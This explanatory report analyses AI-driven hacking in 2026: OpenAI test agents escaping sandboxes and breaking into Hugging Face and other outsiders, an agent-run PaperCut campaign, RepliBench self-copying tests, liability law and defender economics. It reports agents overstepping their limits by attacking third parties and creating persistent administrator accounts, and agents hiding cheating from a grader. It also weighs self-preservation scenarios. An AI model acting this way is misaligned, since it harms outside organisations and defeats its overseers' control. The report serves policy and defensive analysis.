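| Starting position | Usually outside the victim's network | Often inside the developer's network, with working credentials |
| Stopping point | The operator has what they want or gives up | The task ends, the budget runs out or someone stops the run |
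| Threat of punishment | Can deter the operator | Can deter the developer, but affects the agent only through training |
| Traces | The attacker hides or deletes the prompts | The developer usually has the agent's full records |

A company can hardly estimate how useful it might look to a stuck agent, though it can estimate how attractive it is to thieves. Harrow Freight could become a target because its name resembles one in an exercise, or because an agent guesses that it holds a missing file. The targets in the California lawsuit over OpenAI's agents would be unusual choices for a thief. They include the software collection RubyGems, the Wikimedia Foundation and Australian government websites, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*.

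The starting position matters because companies build their strongest defences against outsiders. An agent that Harrow uses to match invoices already has a login to the invoice server, which an outside attacker would need several stages to get. OpenAI's agents started inside OpenAI, so the company was their first victim. One agent replaced a trusted program in the company's package store with its own version, in an attempt to get the machine it had been assigned to attack to run it. OpenAI found no sign that any machine did. On 19 July, other agents with administrator rights set up connections that may have exposed part of the research systems to internet traffic.

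A criminal may stop to avoid being caught or because they have stolen enough data to sell. An agent without such reasons may continue until something else stops it, so the damage depends on how quickly that happens. On 20 September, an agent in an OpenAI training run escaped its sandbox and contacted an outside chatbot. According to International Business Times UK, California's complaint alleges that OpenAI detected this within minutes, but that nothing stopped the run automatically and it continued for two more hours.

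Fear of prison may keep a person from attacking Harrow, but an agent has no freedom or savings to lose, and how well a warning in its instructions works depends on its training. The law can still be used against the people who decide how to train and contain the agent, so the dispute over responsibility matters for prevention as well as compensation.

If an agent's developer cooperates, investigators can learn much more about the agent's motives than about a criminal's, because they can read its reasoning. OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to hide their cheating from the automatic grader, but stated these plans openly in their reasoning. OpenAI says that the attempts it observed did not change the logs that its graders and monitors read, and that it found little sign that the agents tried to mislead human reviewers.

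Outsiders have far less evidence about an attack's origin than the AI company does. In May 2026, RubyGems had to suspend new registrations after an attack involving hundreds of packages. Independent researchers later linked it to OpenAI's agents, partly because some package names contained "oai", according to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026). OpenAI said it was investigating. The names are weak evidence because anyone could have included "oai" in them, and only OpenAI's own records could establish whether its agents were responsible.

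### Mixed cases

Suppose a criminal tells an agent to copy Harrow's payroll. The agent can't get in directly, so it breaks into the company that maintains Harrow's payroll software and enters from there. The attack on Harrow is misuse, because the criminal wanted it. The attack on the software company, which the criminal may never have heard of, exceeds the criminal's orders and resembles what OpenAI's agents did.

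Investigators would rarely be able to tell the two apart, because they would need to see the order the agent was given. Even the order may not be enough, because a short one sets few limits that an agent could exceed. SlashGear's *Google Issues Ominous Warning* explains that an ARTEX user only has to supply a target and an objective. Giving an agent so much freedom can also hurt the criminal. The ransomware agent that never saved its encryption key left its operator without a key to sell to the victim.

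In another kind of mixed case, a person releases an agent and lets it choose its own attacks. Google found one such system, exploit_agent, on an exposed server. It was set up to select flaws and launch exploits without human approval. Its operator may not have known which companies it would attack, but this is still misuse because the operator wanted attacks of that kind.

This reasoning has an old precedent. In 1988, Robert Morris released a program that copied itself from computer to computer and disrupted much of the early internet. It needed no further direction from him, and he had not meant it to do so much damage. Even so, a US appeals court upheld his conviction in 1991, as *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026) explains.

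People can also deliberately reuse methods from unsanctioned attacks. OpenAI expects criminals to copy the way its agents shared discoveries and divided up work, and to use it against companies. A defender would then face the same kind of attack, but a person would have chosen the target.

### Which safeguards work against which attacks?

| Safeguard | Against misuse | Against unsanctioned attacks |
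|---|---|---|
| Refusing harmful requests | Helps if the model recognises the purpose | Helps little, because the request is legitimate |
| Account bans and identity checks | Help with models that a company hosts | Don't help, because the user is honest |
| Training that doesn't reward break-ins | Helps little against a direct order | Helps |
| Narrow permissions and isolation | Don't help, because the attacker sets them | Help |
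| Filters and monitors that examine an agent's actions | Help with hosted models | Help if they are switched on |
| The victim's own defences | Help | Help |

Misuse and misaligned agents require different defenses. Refusals, bans and identity checks restrict users, so they could not have prevented the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI's own researchers would have passed any identity check and had not asked for anything criminal. Training, permissions and isolation restrict agents, but a criminal who runs an open-weight model on a rented server decides what the agent can reach and isn't limited by anyone else's sandbox.

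Filters and monitors help against both misuse and misaligned agents because they check what the agent does, regardless of who intended it. OpenAI says the filters on its commercial products would have flagged the agents' work on ExploitGym as unsafe. But a test of hacking ability can't run with those filters on, because they would block the hacking it measures. Such a test therefore depends much more on isolation and monitoring than a commercial product does.

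METR has testified to the US Congress that many leading developers rely mainly on other AI systems to watch models under test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*). Instructions are a weak barrier against an agent that disregards them. OpenAI now recommends several overlapping but independent controls.

Several controls together stop more escapes if they fail independently. Suppose three controls each stop 90% of escape attempts, and 20,000 agents each try once. If the controls fail independently, one attempt in 1,000 gets past all three, and 20 agents escape. If all three depend on one program and fail together, one attempt in ten succeeds, and 2,000 agents escape. Artifactory came close to being such a program at OpenAI, because it supplied the agents' software, carried their messages and gave them a route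 to the internet.

The victim's defences also work against both kinds of attack, since patching a server fixes the flaw regardless of who is attacking. These defences are the only safeguards in the table that Harrow controls if the attacking agent belongs to somebody else.

### Could an agent copy itself and keep running?

An unsanctioned attack is much more serious if the developer can't end it. In this scenario, an agent obtains computers or money, copies its model onto machines its developer doesn't control, and keeps operating after the developer tries to switch it off. The incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI did not go that far. OpenAI's agents used outside machines to store files and relay commands, but OpenAI could still stop them by shutting down their model.

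OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work with the internal model's family by 23 July, but it then found another version in light use and shut that down on 29 July. Even with full access to its own computers, OpenAI had missed this version for six days, although nothing suggests that the version was hiding.

In April 2025, AISI published RepliBench, a collection of tests that divides self-copying into four abilities. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, was more likely than not to succeed within ten attempts on 15 of the 20 groups of tasks, but on only nine in their hardest versions. AISI concluded that the models of the time did not pose a credible threat of self-replication. The evidence from 2026 is less direct, because it comes from hacking tests and real incidents rather than tests of self-copying:

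| Ability | RepliBench, 2025 | Related evidence from 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Obtaining computers and money | Models could rent cloud computers but struggled with identity checks | Agents directed by criminals stole paid access to AI models; OpenAI's agents used other people's accounts |
| Taking a copy of the model | Models could copy out parameters protected by simple security | Mythos Preview took over AISI's undefended company network in six runs out of ten |
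| Starting the copy on new machines | Models could write programs that spread themselves | OpenAI's agents ran code on 41 Hugging Face workers, though not a copy of their model |
| Keeping the copy running | Models struggled to set up lasting installations | Agents at OpenAI created 22 administrator accounts, and later agents regained control with keys left by earlier ones |

The advance in hacking since 2025 has probably made it easier to steal credentials and model parameters, but it helps less with running a stolen copy. A model with a trillion parameters of two bytes each would be a 2-terabyte file, which takes about four and a half hours to send over a connection of one gigabit per second. Just holding it in memory would take 25 chips with 80 gigabytes each. If each chip rents for $2 an hour, one copy costs $1,200 a day, and someone would probably notice the bill.

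An agent that runs on an open-weight model does not need to steal the model's parameters, because anyone can download them. Such models are also often smaller and cheaper to run. The scenario could therefore begin as misuse, with a person deliberately releasing an agent and telling it to survive. The agent would not need its own goal of surviving beyond that instruction.

Copies would also have to spread faster than people removed them. Suppose there are 100 copies, each with a 5% chance per day of setting up another, and cloud companies find and delete 10% a day. After 30 days, about 21 would be left. If the companies deleted only 2% a day, there would be about 243. None of the evidence in the table measures either rate against defenders who are trying to remove the agent.

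The agents' behaviour in 2026 also gives little sign of the self-preservation motive this scenario requires. Staying in operation helps with many goals, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts, but some agents in the Hugging Face attack gave up their own runs to help others. Their lasting accounts and stored keys are better explained as tools for their tasks. This is only mildly reassuring, because an agent whose task has no clear end could have the same reason to keep itself running.

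### Who is legally responsible?

Computer-crime law mostly depends on what a person intended, so it suits misuse well. The main American hacking law, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), punishes people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation. *The legal questions raised by agentic AI hacks* (Johnson, 2026) explains that prosecutors must be ready to prove that the defendant knew, at the time, the facts that made the access unauthorised. The hacker who attacked the online shops evidently knew those facts. But no one at OpenAI ordered the break-in at Hugging Face, and the company says it learned of its agents' role only afterwards.

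Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, told a Senate hearing that the reports on OpenAI's agents would read like a criminal indictment if one replaced "AI agent" with "OpenAI employee". An employer can be liable for an employee's wrongful conduct, but courts have not treated software as an employee. They also cannot easily find criminal intent in the agent. The Straits Times' *When rogue AI launches a cyberattack, who is legally responsible?* quotes Matthew Tokson of the University of Utah, who doubts that courts are ready to recognise such intent in anything that isn't human.

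Cohen and colleagues see a way around this in the CFAA's recklessness provision. They argue that a company may have recklessly ignored a known risk if it tells a capable model to exploit software, switches off its safeguards and leaves it a route to the internet. But the provision they quote covers a person who "intentionally accesses" a computer and then recklessly causes damage, so someone must still have intended the access, even if they didn't intend the damage. Morris, unlike OpenAI, had written his program to enter other people's computers.

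Repeated incidents may weaken this defence. Elimu Kajunju, a lawyer quoted by Johnson, argues that only the first company this happened to could say it didn't know its agents might break in. His argument is persuasive about knowledge of the general risk, but a company can know that its agents sometimes attack outsiders without knowing that they are attacking a particular company without permission. Leonard Bailey, a former head of a cybersecurity unit at the US Justice Department, told Johnson that he would not pursue a CFAA charge under the present law.

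Prosecutors have received inconsistent guidance. An executive order of June 2026 told the Attorney General to prioritize cases against people who use AI to break into computers. But in September, FBI Director Kash Patel suggested that the bureau should pursue people who create models intending to commit a crime, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI agents are hacking companies. Who's legally responsible?* (2026). Patel's approach would cover a criminal who builds an attack agent, but not a developer whose test goes wrong.

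In August, a federal appeals court also considered who "accesses" a computer when an agent does it. The case was a dispute between Amazon and Perplexity, whose agent can shop on Amazon's website for its users. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) reports that the court held that the user, not Perplexity, accessed Amazon's computers. This may protect companies that supply agents, but it helps a developer less when its own staff give the agent its task. Because the decision concerned a temporary order and the users had wanted the agent to visit Amazon, it doesn't settle who accesses the computer when an agent goes somewhere its user never mentioned.

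In October, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy proposed basing liability on precautions rather than intent. Under their AI Agent Accountability Act, a developer would be liable if it had reason to know that its agent could hack and failed to take reasonable safeguards, according to MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking*. People who knowingly run an agent that recklessly causes hacking damage would also be liable. Contracts may shift the cost to customers. Dickinson Wright describes one large provider whose terms make business customers "solely responsible" for its AI's mistakes, so Harrow could be held responsible for an agent it had bought and barely understood.

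### California's suit against OpenAI

Civil law allows some claims without proof that anyone intended a break-in. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, said in July that his company would not sue for the time being. California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, in the first state lawsuit over these attacks, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*.

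California claims that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law by misleading the public about how safely it tested its models and by letting agents enter other people's systems. It also claims that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning a harm to a community or a large number of people. The state argues that the danger outweighs the social value of unsafe tests, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

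The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the attack on Hugging Face "entirely foreseeable". It alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, tested them in a flawed environment and ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped. It also says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, although the company had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. A loss of control is not necessarily a successful attack, and no court has tested the allegations.

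OpenAI rejected the accusations. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, said the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has identified, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). He also said OpenAI had published a technical report and a separate independent one, informed the affected organisations and strengthened its safeguards, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. The state accuses the company of withholding details of the other incidents, but OpenAI says it has cooperated constructively.

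Similar incidents at other developers may show that the problem is hard to avoid, but they don't show that OpenAI took reasonable care. Most also became public only after July, so they are poor evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen before the attack. OpenAI's own records are better evidence, and they support California's case. Agents had attacked Artifactory in May and taken it over in June, and staff had let the test continue after an alarm. OpenAI can reply that nobody had yet seen hundreds of agents attack another company together, but a court might only require it to have foreseen a break-in, whatever the size.

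The complaint is less accurate about how OpenAI discovered the attack. It says OpenAI claims it learned that it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it, but in OpenAI's account, its staff followed an internal alarm to the stolen credentials and then contacted Hugging Face.

California wants the court to order safer testing, make OpenAI give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, and fine each of the two named defendants $2,500 per violation. The penalties would total $400,000 if the court counted each of 80 losses of control as a violation, or $88 million if it counted each of the roughly 17,600 actions that Hugging Face recovered. An order restricting how OpenAI may train and test its models could cost the company more than either penalty.

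## Do defenders gain as much as attackers?

An agent does the same work searching Harrow Freight's tracking software for flaws whether an attacker or the software's maker runs it. The attacker can turn a flaw into an exploit, and the maker can write a fix. Meserole lists other uses for defenders, such as testing patches, sorting through alerts and rewriting old programs in safer languages.

Software makers have some advantages over attackers, because they always have the source code and can search a new version for vulnerabilities before any customer installs it. A company that runs the software can also slow an intruder. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) gives the examples of locking accounts, limiting transfers and requiring a person's approval for risky actions.

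An attacker needs only one flaw that works, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a fix, check that it doesn't break anything else and install it on every machine it is meant to protect. Atkinson reports in *Security Stagflation* that seven systems in the final of the AI Cyber Challenge, a 2025 competition for automated defence systems, found 18 real flaws that the organisers hadn't planted but produced patches for only 11.

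### Exposure

The danger from a flaw depends on how long attackers can use it and on how many systems:

exposure = days from working exploit to installed patch × number of unpatched systems

Suppose 1,000 companies run Harrow's tracking software. An exploit appears ten days after the patch is released, and every company installs the patch after 40 days. Each company is exposed for 30 days, for a total of 30,000 system-days. If half the companies had patched before the exploit appeared, the total would be 15,000. Real companies patch at different times, so an exact figure would add up the days each system was exposed.

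Attackers have become much faster at exploiting flaws, while defenders have recently become slower at patching them. Google's Mandiant team found that attackers began exploiting a flaw on average 63 days after its patch in 2018, one day before it in 2024, and an estimated seven days before it in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. Verizon studied more than 13,000 organisations for its latest report and found that the median time to fully patch a flaw had risen from 32 days to 43, according to CyberScoop.

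With the 2018 exploit time, a company that took 43 days to patch would have finished 20 days before the attacks began. With the 2025 time, attackers could use the flaw for 50 days before the company patched it. This comparison is rough because it combines a mean with a median from different data. A few early attacks can also lower the mean a lot. If attackers exploit nine flaws ten days after the patch and a tenth flaw 160 days before it, the mean is minus seven days, even though prompt patching would have prevented nine of the ten attacks.

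AI probably explains little of this change. Mandiant's head, Jurgen Kutscher, doesn't consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI (Kutscher (2026), in *M-Trends 2026*). Companies were therefore already patching too slowly when agents arrived, and further speed on the attackers' side matters less than it might seem. Exploits arriving another week earlier would increase the 50 days by 14%, to 57, while patching twice as fast would reduce them by 43%, to about 28.

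The second part of the formula, the number of unpatched systems, has grown too. Abbasi (2026), in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*, analysed more than a billion records from customers of the security company Qualys, covering flaws on a US government list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have used. In 2025, 35% of the affected systems still had the flaw 28 days after it was listed, up from 27% a year earlier. Over four years, the number still unpatched at that point rose from 31 million to 184 million, while the share fell from about 45% to 35%. Some of the growth may come from Qualys scanning more machines, and the company sells products for this problem.

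### The PaperCut campaign

PaperCut published a warning about two flaws in its printer software on 27 August 2026. An AI-assisted campaign against its customers began four days later, on 31 August. GreyNoise found that the attacker, who probably spoke Russian, set up an empty workspace that afternoon and broke into a real server in Australia just under four hours later. In that time, the attacker's AI tools compared the old and new versions of the software, built exploits and tested them.

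Hundreds of agents joined the campaign the next morning, running on OpenAI's Codex harness with a DeepSeek model. They entered 11 organisations in 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. By the end of 2 September, they had broken into at least 440 servers at 395 identified organisations in 48 countries. Nearly half of the servers were in education. The attacker had told the agents to avoid 28 countries, but 20 of the servers were in those countries, and GreyNoise doesn't know why.

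Far fewer victims lost control of their whole network:

| What the attacker achieved | Number |
|---|---|
| Ran commands on the PaperCut server | 440 |
| Collected credentials | 280 |
| Took secrets stored by the operating system or network | 147 |
| Gained administrator rights over the whole network | 12 |

The last figure is partly a result of the attacker's choice not to follow up every break-in. When the agents gained full control, they took between 5 and 144 minutes. Ordinary defences also helped. A Cloudflare filter blocked one attack, and one of the three routes to full control relied on flaws from 2021 that some victims had never patched.

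More than 1,000 PaperCut servers were reachable from the internet, according to SecurityWeek, and US federal agencies had until 14 September to patch theirs. The last break-in that GreyNoise recorded was on 2 September, so an agency that patched on the deadline would have been 12 days too late to prevent it.

Even immediate patching might not have been enough. Attackers had been using the flaws since at least 26 August, the day before the warning, according to Beazley Security's *Critical RCE Vulnerabilities in PaperCut NG/MF* (2026). PaperCut then issued a second emergency patch because there were ways around the first (OODA Loop's *More Details Emerge on Exploited PaperCut Vulnerabilities*). A company could have protected itself during those days by taking the server off the public internet.

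### Garfinkel and Dafoe's argument

If both sides keep getting better at finding flaws, the advantage may change hands. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, modelled a program with N flaws, of which the attacker can find A and the defender D. As long as neither can find more than N, the attacker can expect to hold this many flaws that the defender has missed:

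A × (N − D)/N

The fraction is the share of flaws that the defender hasn't found. Suppose Harrow's tracking software has 100 flaws and both sides are equally good at finding them. The last column adds a complication that isn't in the original model, a defender who fixes only half of what it finds:

| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's usable flaws if the defender fixes all it finds | If the defender fixes half |
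|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 9.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90 | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 |

At first, the two sides rarely find the same flaws, so more searching gives the attacker more flaws to use. Beyond the halfway point, the defender has found most of what the attacker finds, and the attacker's advantage shrinks to nothing. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect the same pattern in ground invasions, where a defending army leaves gaps in its line until it is large enough to cover the whole border.

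The model rests on three assumptions: the two sides' discoveries are unrelated, nobody adds new flaws, and twice the effort finds twice as many flaws. Relaxing the first helps defenders, because if both sides use similar AI models, they will tend to find the same flaws, and the defender can fix those. The two PHP flaws fit this pattern, since three companies found them separately with AI tools. Relaxing the second helps attackers, because the defender will never find every flaw if programmers add them faster than it can find them.

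The last column of the table shows that a defender that fixes half or fewer of the flaws it finds never reaches the point where more searching by both sides starts to help it. Finding flaws with AI is therefore not enough to reach the later stage that favours defence.

The problem is worse for companies that seldom install updates. In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Murphy and Stone (2025) argue that these "trailing-edge organizations" are common. They cite a UK government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks, and only 40% had adopted two-factor authentication. Even a company with such an update policy could have had its PaperCut server compromised if it took the full two weeks.

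The company Harrow runs tracking software that is two years out of date. If the software's maker and an attacker each independently find 90 of its 100 flaws, the attacker has nine that work against customers who install every update. Against Harrow, all 90 work, and the attacker can learn of about nine more by studying the maker's patches, for a total of about 99. When the maker finds and patches more flaws, Harrow becomes more exposed unless it installs the patches.

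Murphy and Stone think such companies have survived partly because there were too few skilled attackers to reach them all. Agents weaken that protection. Some will benefit from other people's work, for example if Google runs their servers, but many also depend on their own software, which nobody else will fix.

### Early access for defenders

AI developers can try to give defenders a head start by restricting access to their most capable models. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing in April 2026, and OpenAI has similar programmes called Trusted Access for Cyber and Daybreak. The head start lasts until attackers can get an equally good model without restrictions.

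AISI estimated in July that leading Chinese open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 4 to 7 months on hacking tasks, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, performed about as well on short tasks as Claude Opus 4.6, released that February. On cyber ranges, it matched only Opus 4.5 from November 2025, though AISI tested fewer ranges than short tasks and considers that comparison weaker. Open-weight models can also be much cheaper to run. A full run on The Last Ones, AISI's simulated company network, cost about $85 with either Opus model and an estimated $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, which didn't get as far.

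If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warns against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance. The Decoder reports that in a later test by AISI and its American counterpart, the open-weight Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models at writing exploits. Restricting access to a model may itself lengthen the lag, because developers without access can't train their own models on its answers.

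A head start of four to seven months is roughly 120 to 210 days. Suppose a partner finds a flaw on the first day, the maker takes two weeks to patch it and a customer takes 43 days to install the patch. The customer is safe after 57 days, well within the head start. But if the maker needs the conventional 90 days, the total is 133 days, which is too long if the head start is four months. With the same delays, a customer would not be safe from a flaw found three months into the programme until day 223, which is too late even if the head start is seven months.

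Early access therefore works best for software whose makers respond quickly and whose updates install automatically, such as web browsers. It helps Harrow much less. By May, the makers of open-source software had patched only a small fraction of the flaws Mythos Preview had found. The PaperCut campaign did not need a restricted model. Restricting the best models gives defenders more time to prepare for attacks that require them, but many companies remain vulnerable to attacks that use weaker models.

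### When safeguards block defenders

The safeguards on commercial models can't always distinguish an attack from an investigation of one. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to analyse records of the attack with Claude Opus and Claude Fable. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because the records contained attack commands, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. The team instead used GLM-5.2, running on its own computers, to reconstruct the attack. Running the model locally also kept the stolen credentials in the records from leaving the company.

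Hugging Face has unusual expertise in running open-weight models. If Harrow's commercial model refused to help during an attack, the firm would probably have no replacement ready. An attacker using an open-weight model wouldn't face the same refusal, so the safeguard would hinder only the defender.

Refusals are still useful, since they slowed participants in RAND's trial and hinder criminals who rely on commercial models. However, defenders need to be exempted from them before an emergency begins. OpenAI later added Hugging Face to its trusted access programme, but a company that has to prove its identity during an attack may get permission too late.

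### Paid security testing

A company that wants outsiders to look for flaws can pay for a penetration test or run a bug bounty, which offers a reward to anyone who reports a real flaw. Agents reduce the work of searching in both cases, but somebody still has to check the results.

Suppose Harrow's software supplier receives 20 bounty reports a month, five of them real, and takes three hours to check each one. That is 12 hours of checking for each real flaw. If agents raise the total to 400 reports a month, 20 of them real, the supplier learns of four times as many flaws but needs 60 hours of checking for each. The 1,200 hours of checking a month would occupy about seven full-time employees.

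cURL, a widely used tool for transferring data, ended its paid bounty for reporting flaws after poor and AI-assisted reports overwhelmed the people checking them, though it still accepts reports through other channels. HackerOne, a company that runs bounties, paused new submissions to its programme for open-source software because maintainers couldn't fix flaws as fast as people found them. Atkinson, who cites both cases, argues that the scarce skill is now deciding which flaws matter.

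A penetration tester might therefore spend less time searching for flaws and more time proving that an attacker could reach them on the customer's network. Harrow gains little from a list of 300 flaws if it can fix only ten this month. It would pay for evidence about which ten to fix, and for another test to check that the repairs worked. Cheap agents could also repeat a test after every software update, whereas a firm of Harrow's size might otherwise pay for one test a year.

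The customer also takes on a new risk. A human tester who finds a supplier's password knows to ask before using it, but agents in several 2026 tests attacked real outsiders. A contract listing the permitted systems is weak protection against such attacks, so the tester should also block the agent's access to all other systems.

### Optimists and pessimists

Both sides of this debate can cite real figures, partly because they define the offense-defense balance differently. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that the term can refer to spending, damage or the difficulty of an attack. For example, attacks could become easier and more frequent while the average attack does less harm.

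The optimists' best long-term evidence is that defenders now notice intruders much sooner. The median time before discovery in Mandiant's investigations fell from 146 days in 2015 to 14 in 2025, according to SecurityWeek, but it was lower still in 2023, at 10 days. The median also falls when attackers finish quickly or announce themselves with a ransom note. Kutscher reports that victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier, and this rise is a better sign that companies are watching more closely.

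Atkinson cites an analysis by FIRST, an association of incident-response teams, which found that the number of flaws companies urgently need to patch had stayed almost flat even as the number published rose. Only about 7% of the flaws published in 2026 were known to be exploited or reasonably likely to be. A company that can identify the urgent flaws doesn't need to keep up with all the others.

More attacks don't have to mean proportionally more successful ones. If each independent layer of defence stops nine attacks in ten, one more layer cancels out a tenfold increase in attacks, and three more layers cancel out a thousandfold increase. Golden Gate Institute's *The Cybersecurity Equilibrium* points out that some attackers may also hold back for reasons that AI doesn't change, such as fear of retaliation.

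Pessimists can reply that many companies don't maintain the layers they already have. Verizon found that in 2025 organisations fully fixed only 26% of the vulnerabilities on the US government's list of exploited flaws, down from 38% the year before. Even optimists would fix these flaws first. Over the same period, the number of newly published serious flaws that attackers exploited rose from 71 to 146, according to the security company Rapid7 (2026).

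This happened before agents could carry out most of an intrusion. Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that defences have long relied on a shortage of skilled attackers, and that attackers can now use readily available expertise against the weakest point, while defenders have to protect every point. The PaperCut campaign is strong evidence for this, since a single operation reached hundreds of schools and other organisations within two days.

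Defenders' speed relative to attackers may matter more than the number of attacks. In the model in *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales*, a small gain in relative speed can offset an exponential increase in attacks, and a small loss does as much harm. An automatic lockout can act as quickly as an agent, but a software update at Harrow still waits until someone has time to install it.
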